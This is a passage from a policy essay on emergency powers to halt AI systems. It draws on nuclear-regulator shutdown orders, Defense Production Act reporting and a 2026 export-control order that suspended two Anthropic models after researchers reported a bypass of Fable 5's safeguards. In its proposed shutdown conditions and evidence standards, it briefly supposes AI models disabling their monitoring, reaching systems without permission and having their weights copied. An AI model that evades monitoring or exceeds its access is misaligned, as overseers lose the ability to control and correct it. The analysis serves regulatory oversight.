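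The procedure favors the NRC in other ways too. The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the challenge. A ruling against the company is the agency's final decision on immediate effect, but if the company wins, the order still stays in force until the commissioners who head the agency decide otherwise. The regulation requires the officer to rule "expeditiously" but sets no deadline for either decision, so a company could win its challenge and remain closed for weeks. The order also has no expiration date, unlike the SEC's trading suspensions, which end after ten days. An AI law that copied this procedure should add a deadline of a few days for each decision and let the order lapse if the agency misses one.

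Many companies never use these rights, because they agree to the order. Headwaters Wire's *NRC order makes TRISO-X weld corrective actions binding at Oak Ridge site* (2026) describes a typical bargain. After inspectors found an apparent violation at a building site in March 2026, the company TRISO-X promised to correct it and waived its right to a hearing, and the NRC agreed not to impose a penalty. The order took effect when the NRC issued it on October 21, more than seven months after the inspection, so immediate effect doesn't always mean there is an emergency.

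### What the 2025 overhaul changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 18 months. The procedure for emergency orders has barely changed so far.

The NRC did amend the regulation on March 30, 2026, but through a separate rule that created a new kind of reactor licence and extended the provisions on changing a licence to cover it. The larger reform concerns hearings on licence applications. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed no changes to section 2.202, but it would have revised the general requirements for hearing requests, which a plant's neighbors must meet to contest an order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the final version aims to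 finish most licensing hearings in about a year. That may be reasonable for a company waiting to build a reactor, but it would be far too slow for a company that the government has just shut down.

The procedure could still change. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that in September the NRC expected to finish more than a dozen of the rules under that order, but not until 2027. These include a broad revision of reactor licensing and safety oversight that the NRC (2026) proposed in July.

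### Why the NRC rarely needs an order

A reactor can't run without a licence, and the licence specifies when the operator must shut it down. Most safety shutdowns happen without any decision by the NRC.

The fastest reactor shutdowns are automatic. Sensors track the reactor's power, pressure and temperature, typically with four sensors for each important quantity. When two of the four readings cross a set limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction within seconds. One broken sensor therefore can't trigger a shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

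Slower problems fall under the technical specifications, a part of the licence that lists the equipment that must be working and the limits the operator must respect. Each entry sets out what the operator must do if it can't comply, and how quickly. At a typical reactor of the most common American type, an operator who has run out of permitted remedies must, without being told, start preparing to shut down within one hour, stop the nuclear reaction within seven hours and have the reactor cold within 37.

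The operator can ask the NRC not to enforce a limit for a short time, for example when a shutdown would be riskier than a brief repair. In an emergency, the operator may also depart from the licence if this is immediately necessary to protect the public. But the operator needs the NRC's approval to change the specifications permanently.

The NRC also has two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They have the same access as the plant's employees, who may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can't close a plant themselves, but they can alert the officials who have that power.

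The NRC's commissioners voted in March 2026 for changes that, together with other cuts, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The resident inspectors stay, but visits by specialist teams from the regional offices become smaller and less frequent. The NRC says that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many inspections found little. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed.

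### Closing plants and ordering upgrades

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors in Maine, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia to shut down within 48 hours. An engineering firm had used a computer program that added up earthquake forces incorrectly, so that some cancelled out in the calculation when they might not have in a real earthquake. Pipes that were supposed to survive an earthquake might therefore have broken. Nobody had found a broken pipe, and no earthquake was expected. The NRC acted because it could no longer trust the calculation it had relied on when it licensed the reactors. The reactors returned to service after engineers redid the calculations and strengthened pipe supports where necessary.

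On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because of its staff's conduct rather than its equipment. The order came after the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It also blamed the managers, who knew or should have known. The first of the two reactors reopened about two years later, after the company had changed its management and retrained its staff. An AI regulator could face a similar case if a developer's tests were sound but its employees ignored the alarms.

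The other two uses did not close any plants. In February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered every operating plant to strengthen its security by the end of August. Most details were secret, so outsiders could hardly judge whether the measures were necessary. The NRC did not put its new security requirements into an ordinary rule until 2009.

In March 2012, a year after the meltdowns at Fukushima, the commission issued three more orders. They required portable equipment to keep reactors cool without normal power, better vents at reactors similar to those at Fukushima, and instruments to measure the water level in pools of used fuel. The duty to comply began at once, but the companies had almost a year to submit detailed plans and, in general, until the end of 2016 to carry them out.

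The order allowed more than four years for the work, and the best reason for making it effective immediately is that a hearing could otherwise have delayed even the planning. An AI regulator could use the same method to make developers protect their models' weights better, with a plan due in weeks and the slower work done in stages. But the NRC was in effect making rules for a whole industry without the usual public comments, so an order of this kind should last only long enough for the agency to write a proper rule.

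### The missed alarm at Davis-Besse

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles on top of a reactor. The nozzles are metal tubes that pass through the reactor's steel lid and guide the control rods. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

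That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors what they knew about their own nozzles. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, preferred to wait until the reactor's next refueling shutdown, in spring 2002.

The NRC's staff had good reason to worry, because by November inspections had found leaking nozzles at all six of the other operating reactors from the same manufacturer. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leak through the wall of the reactor system and required a shutdown within hours if the operator found one. But FirstEnergy had not found one, because it had not looked properly. Years of boric acid deposits from leaking water had covered part of the lid.

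The staff drafted an order to shut down the plant by December 31. FirstEnergy then offered to shut it down on February 16. Until then, the company would run the reactor slightly cooler, keep its backup equipment available and assign an extra operator to emergency duties. The staff accepted in late November and never issued the order.

In March 2002, one of the cracked nozzles tipped over while workers were repairing it. Boric acid had eaten away the steel that should have held the nozzle, leaving a cavity more than six inches deep. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the water, which was at about 150 times normal air pressure. GAO later called this the most serious safety problem at an American commercial nuclear plant since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

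Nobody at the NRC had predicted the acid cavity. The staff were worried about cracks, and their risk estimate didn't include such a cavity. But the inspection they wanted would have found it, which is a good reason to order an inspection even when the theory behind it is incomplete.

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the legal question was whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and said the decision was based on safety.

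GAO's 2004 report makes that defense hard to accept in full. It found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to close a plant and had documented its reasons poorly. The staff underestimated the risk, and even their estimate exceeded what the NRC would generally accept. GAO also found that the NRC had inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant a good performer. Inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion but did not understand how serious they were. These findings are a reason for concern about the NRC's 2026 decision to inspect plants less because they have performed well.

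FirstEnergy shares the blame. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. The delay did not save money, since Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004 and repairs and replacement power cost the company more than $600 million.

### Shutdown conditions for AI

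Mark and Scher suggest the NRC as a model because it makes companies build accident prevention into a reactor before they may run it. For AI, they would require measures such as cutting servers off from the internet and preventing the theft of model weights. Technical specifications would add rules for what the developer must do when such a measure fails. These rules might look like this, though the time limits are only illustrations.

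| If this happens | The developer must | Within |
|---|---|---|
| The system that records what AI agents do stops working | Restore it or pause the agents | 1 hour |
| A model gets into a computer system without permission | Cut its internet access and tell the regulator | 2 hours |
| Weights turn up on a server that is not on the approved list | Close the connection and secure the other copies | At once |
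| A required safety test is overdue | Run it or stop using the new version | 7 days |

Rules like these would solve the regulator's worst problem: the developer nearly always learns of trouble before the regulator does. Under the NRC's system, an operator who knows of a problem isn't allowed to wait and see whether the government notices. It is also easier to argue about the limits in advance than during an emergency, when stopping may cost the developer millions of dollars a day.

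The last row of the table matters most. Davis-Besse had a strict rule against leaks and a short deadline, but neither helped because nobody checked the reactor lid properly. An AI developer could likewise comply with a rule about dangerous abilities by not testing for them, so a missing test has to be a reason to stop, as missing information is in a drug trial.

AI developers have no federal licences to attach such conditions to, but many publish safety frameworks. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, so a shutdown condition in a framework would have some legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company under pressure could loosen a limit just before reaching it. The law could follow the NRC's approach by requiring outside approval before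 a developer weakens a shutdown condition, while letting it tighten one freely.

### Resident evaluators

Some members of Congress want to place government evaluators inside AI companies. The NRC's experience suggests that access to records matters more than being on site. A nuclear inspector can see rust by walking around a plant, but most problems with an AI model are visible only in records. Evaluators would need to read logs of internal use, incident reports and failed test results without the developer choosing which ones they see.

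They would also need specialists to call on. The Davis-Besse inspectors were at the plant every week and still misjudged what they saw. Two people at an AI company could not be experts in all of computer security, biology and model training. But they could notice that a monitoring system had been off for three days and send the records to CAISI, whose staff could compare them with problems at other developers. Similarly, a single nuclear plant had little reason to suspect its nozzles until the NRC combined findings from several plants.

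Evaluators may become too friendly with the company they oversee, particularly if they hope it will hire them at several times their government salary. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. An AI law should set a similar limit for evaluators and make them wait before taking a job with a developer they have overseen.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1979 the NRC closed five reactors because it had lost confidence in a calculation. In 2001 it applied a very different standard and let a reactor keep running because it could not prove that the reactor was damaged, although every comparable reactor had leaked.

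The 1979 approach protects the public better, but it would work badly if an AI regulator copied it unchanged. Nobody can yet give reasonable assurance that a frontier model is safe in every respect. If the lack of such assurance were enough to justify an immediate order, an official could close any AI company at any time.

The 1979 orders had a narrower basis, an error in one particular calculation. A developer that releases an AI model gives reasons for thinking it safe, for example that the model could not design dangerous viruses when tested, or that a filter blocks such requests. An AI law could similarly let the regulator restrict the model if there were adequate evidence that one of those reasons was false and that nothing else would prevent the harm. A judge can examine such a specific claim within days.

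The regulator should need less evidence to order a test than to order a shutdown. Suppose three similarly trained models have all tried to disable their monitoring, and the developer of a fourth has not checked whether its model does the same. The three cases justify an order to test the fourth model within a week or stop using it, even though they don't prove anything about that model. The staff's draft for Davis-Besse was essentially an order of this type, but testing the reactor required shutting it down, which made the test expensive. Most AI tests can run on a separate copy while customers keep using the model, so the regulator would have much less reason to bargain over the date.

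The law should also specify how officials may consider cost. Cost is a sensible reason to choose a partial restriction, or to give hospitals more time to switch to another model, but it should not influence whether officials believe the evidence. If officials draft an order and then drop it, one of them should have to sign a written explanation at the time. At Davis-Besse, investigators had to reconstruct afterwards why officials had dropped the order.

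## Defense Production Act reporting under Executive Order 14110

No federal official can read an AI company's records at will, as nuclear inspectors can at a plant, so in October 2023 President Biden tried to get some of the same information by requiring developers to report it. His Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep the military supplied during the Korean War. The reporting began within three months and ended a year later, when President Trump revoked the order.

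### What the Act allows

The Act lets the President direct parts of American industry in the interest of "national defense", which in 1950 meant military and atomic energy programs. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure to the definition (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Presidents have since used the Act to get ventilators, vaccines and baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes the Act as a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to it to increase gasoline and diesel production, CBS News reported.

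Four of the Defense Production Act's powers matter most for AI. The possible uses in the table come from the Institute for Law & AI, which considers some of them unlikely.

| Power | What the government can do | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Priority contracts | Make a company fill a government order before its other orders | Get computing power from a cloud company in a crisis |
| Allocation | Decide who gets certain materials, services or facilities | Give chips only to developers that meet safety requirements |
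| Information (section 705) | Demand reports, records and testimony, and inspect premises | Find out who is training which models |
| Voluntary agreements | Approve cooperation between competitors and shield it from antitrust suits | Let developers agree on a pause |

Under section 705, officials can obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". If a company refuses a subpoena, a court can order it to comply. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government may not publish the information the company submitted unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties.

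The Act also exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials must normally allow 30 days for public comments, but in urgent circumstances they can issue a temporary rule without this comment period.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly uses section 705 to survey industries that supply the military. Newsroom America lists a survey, announced in November 2026, that covers about 500 manufacturers and the obstacles to using methods such as 3D printing for defense. When the Institute wrote, BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

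If a developer had reported that its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, section 705 would only have let Commerce ask more questions. When the government wanted two models offline in June 2026, it used export controls.

Allocation comes closer to a stop order. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which wanted scarce masks for American hospitals, used it to stop companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval. The Institute overlooks this case when it says nobody has used allocation since the Cold War. To control the civilian market this way, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense. AI chips might qualify, but a finished model could hardly do so, because anyone with the weights can copy it.

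### What section 4.2 asked for

Section 4.2 of Biden's order applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order provisionally used the amount of computation in training as a test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because such models are usually much smaller. The order was aimed mostly at future models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, a fifth of the general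 threshold.

The reporting requirement also applied to anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster with fast connections between machines in one data center and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Training runs use well under full capacity, so a month is more realistic.

Companies had to report:

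- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful;
- the location and total computing power of each large cluster.

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose these requirements, and companies then had to report "on an ongoing basis". It set no deadline for reporting an accident or a theft of model weights, which a government would most urgently need to know about.

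### One year of reporting

By January 29, 2024, Commerce was requiring companies to report, according to its social media posts. It did not publish its questions or say which companies received them, so outsiders can't judge how much it learned.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system. Every quarter, a company would have had to say whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, with seven days for any follow-up. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this each quarter for nearly two years. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

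The comment period ended on October 11, but BIS never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later, he told officials to review everything the government had done under the order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American leadership in AI.

Section 705 itself was untouched, and any later president could use it to start again. But the timing was unlucky. By outside estimates, the first models above 10^26 operations came out in early 2025, just after the government had stopped asking about them. (The threshold lives on in California's 2025 law on frontier models.)

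### Whether the Act reaches this far

Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that Biden had no authority for section 4.2 of the order. Section 705 of the Act covers information needed for the "enforcement or administration" of the Act, which is meant to ensure the country has what it needs for its defense. Earlier presidents used the Act for supplies such as minerals, masks and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and in Mehra's view the government wanted the reports mainly to prepare future regulation. She adds that the order referred to discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense.

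That last argument is weaker than it looks, because those passages come from other parts of the order. Section 4.2 covered models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, or that might escape control. Mehra also gives little weight to a clause she quotes from section 705, which lets the President collect information to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. A survey of who is training the most powerful models, and how well they guard them against foreign spies, seems to fit that clause fairly well.

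The Institute for Law & AI ranked existing powers by their likely usefulness and put the Defense Production Act first. It calls two common objections legally dubious: that the Act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. It is more troubled by the demand for ongoing reports, since earlier surveys under the Act recorded the state of an industry at one moment. It also notes that the first President Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies. His objection does not bind courts, but it suggests that Biden's use of the power was unusual.

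Mehra expects judges to look for a clear connection, or "nexus", between a president's order and the purposes of the law it relies on. The federal appeals court in Washington applied that test in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about an order by President Clinton on government contracts. She also thinks the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, might apply.

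Yet she concedes that courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A single survey about how companies protect model weights and test for weapons and cyberattack risks would probably survive a lawsuit, but requiring quarterly reports with no end date under the same statutory language is legally riskier.

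No court has settled the matter. No company sued over section 4.2 before Trump revoked it, perhaps because it affected so few companies and the largest developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 to share safety information.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to invoke the Act to gain wider use of an AI model rather than information about its dangers. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

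On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to accept his terms. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that if the company refused, the government might declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software without its agreement. These threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is too risky for the military to use and the second that it is too useful to do without.

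Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the government's power over Anthropic under the Act depends on what it demands. If the government wanted more of the service Anthropic already sold, it could probably use an ordinary priority contract. It would have more trouble removing the restrictions on use, because Commerce's regulations let a company reject a priority order when the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Making Anthropic retrain Claude would be harder still, because a company may also reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained Claude would arguably be a new product.

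Anthropic held out, and on February 27 Hegseth carried out the other threat by designating the company a supply-chain risk. On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation would not hold up in court. They were half right, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). These rulings concerned the designations, so whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to drop its restrictions is still an open question.

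The threat could make future reporting harder, because a developer that honestly reports what its model can do may now wonder whether the Pentagon will use the report to decide what to requisition. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. The confidentiality rule in section 705 deals only with disclosure, so a reporting law for AI should also say what officials may use the information for.

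### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies a few permanent provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements but not section 705. A reporting system based on section 705 could therefore lose its legal basis for weeks because of an unrelated budget dispute, which is roughly what happened to the Act in the autumn of 2025.

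Congress has since extended the Act three times, to January 30, September 30 and then December 11, 2026. The latest extension is a single sentence in a stopgap funding bill, between extensions for a food aid program and chemical safety fees (Congressional Record, 2026). A sunset clause is supposed to make lawmakers reconsider a power, but they have little chance to do so in a bill they have to pass to keep the government open.

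In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the President use priority contracts and allocation only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This requirement would have been a small obstacle for Hegseth, because the President declares national emergencies himself. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

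### Reporting as part of an emergency system

Biden's order shows that a government can start collecting facts about AI in about 90 days, without a new law. A subpoena to one company could be faster. Because the order covered planned training, officials could learn about a model before it existed, while its developer could still improve security fairly easily.

Quarterly reports would be too slow for an emergency. A better system would require a short notice before each large training run, and a report within hours if someone steals the weights or a model gets into systems it was not supposed to reach. It would also have to cover dangerous events at companies below the computing threshold, since smaller models can be stolen or misused too.

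Somebody must also read the reports and be able to act on them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already knew about many of its problems, so more information probably wouldn't have saved it. Congress could give the reports to CAISI, which could compare a developer's results with those from CAISI's own tests. If CAISI found something alarming, it would need to know which official could order the developer to stop and what evidence that official required.

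The reporting duty should be in a statute of its own, so that a president can't revoke it alone. It would also need a better penalty than section 705 provides. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power, and prosecutors would have to prove that somebody refused wilfully, which could take years. A rule like the FDA's on missing information would be simpler. It would bar a developer from releasing a model, or giving it wider access inside the company, until it had filed the required report, so the regulator would rarely need to prosecute.

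## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department heard of a possible danger from two new AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It no longer had a mandatory reporting system for AI developers and used export law instead. Its order lasted 18 days and took both models offline worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

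### From launch to shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models.

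On June 9, before the review existed, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that the president agreed to act.

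Officials and Anthropic spent much of Friday, June 12, on the phone. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which relies largely on accounts from administration officials, reports that officials urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw it.

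At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic cut off all users' access to both models.

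Lutnick restored access in stages. On June 26 he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

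### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because export rules treat foreign citizens with permanent residence like Americans.

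Many people also use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig notes that a request may come from an internal tool or an automated agent, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to check who was behind it. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting off all access may also have served a political purpose.

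Lutnick's second letter avoided the problem by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff. If he had done that on June 12, the security teams using Mythos 5 could have kept working.

### An export licence for one company

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce decides which civilian goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually adds a requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also impose one on a single company's export through a private "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader restriction.

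Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyzes. A section of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

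Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the worry about foreign spies. But it found no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign person in the world. That group includes people with no connection to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer who uses Fable 5 to search documents.

BIS also issued the order, which affected customers around the world, without the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application normally gets. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't require that review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

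### Whether using a model is an export

Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. For example, a company that gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer in California has exported it to India.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and all use of it. Controlling the weights fits the law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

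It is much harder to apply export controls to ordinary use of the model. A user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's servers is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

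Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a problem with this argument. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs in machine-readable form, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct source code from them. If that possibility doesn't make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers controlled technology.

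Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to build hacking tools. That would be a better reason to block those answers than to block the whole model. The government would probably have had a good case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights, but a weak one for restricting everyone else.

No court has ruled on the order. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up, sued the government in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5, had employees in Canada and told the court that losing the model was endangering its business. It argued that the order went beyond every statute Commerce could rely on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which had helped defeat Trump's emergency tariffs at the Supreme Court in February.

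Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Like most SEC trading suspensions, the order ended before a court could review it. Even a longer dispute might have led to only a narrow review, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's provisions on judicial review.

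### A serious exposure or a narrow flaw

The administration says it had a serious warning from a credible source and that Anthropic would not act on it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote the next day that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes another official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told the company that this launch would be the first test of the June 2 order.

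In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It wrote that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, and the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models, since no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass.

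The two sides disagree even about the phone calls. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

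The public evidence favors Anthropic on the size of the flaw. The company later named eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and said each could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. CAISI could easily check such a specific claim. Nearly 80 security executives and experts also wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good".

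The government has not published its evidence, and it may have had other reasons. Albergotti reported, citing one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen individually. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

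Officials could not have known on June 12 everything that came out later. Anthropic had warned that Mythos could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and establishing how much a bypass exposes takes more than an afternoon. After studying the report, the company worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the public could probably have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic built the filter.

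### Haste and retaliation

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the best argument for acting quickly. Nobody can take an ability back once adversaries have it, so a government may reasonably decide not to wait for certainty. Hoefer contrasts two tests. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is.

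Anthropic's defense works only under the test of added danger. That test seems right for an emergency order, because taking one model offline achieves little if attackers can do the same with eight others. Hoefer notes that it is also harder to apply, because officials must know what all the other models can do. They can't find that out in a day, but CAISI could maintain an up-to-date comparison that includes models from China.

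Others suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day proves" he had been right to throw the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Sacks denied that the dispute played any part.

In August, a San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic in that dispute, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the official record behind the government's actions "slim". Her ruling makes the suspicion more plausible, but it concerned other decisions, and Commerce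 may have had different motives in June. Officials soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model with similar abilities, which suggests a wider worry about such models. But that was only a request, whereas the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

### The order and the seven questions

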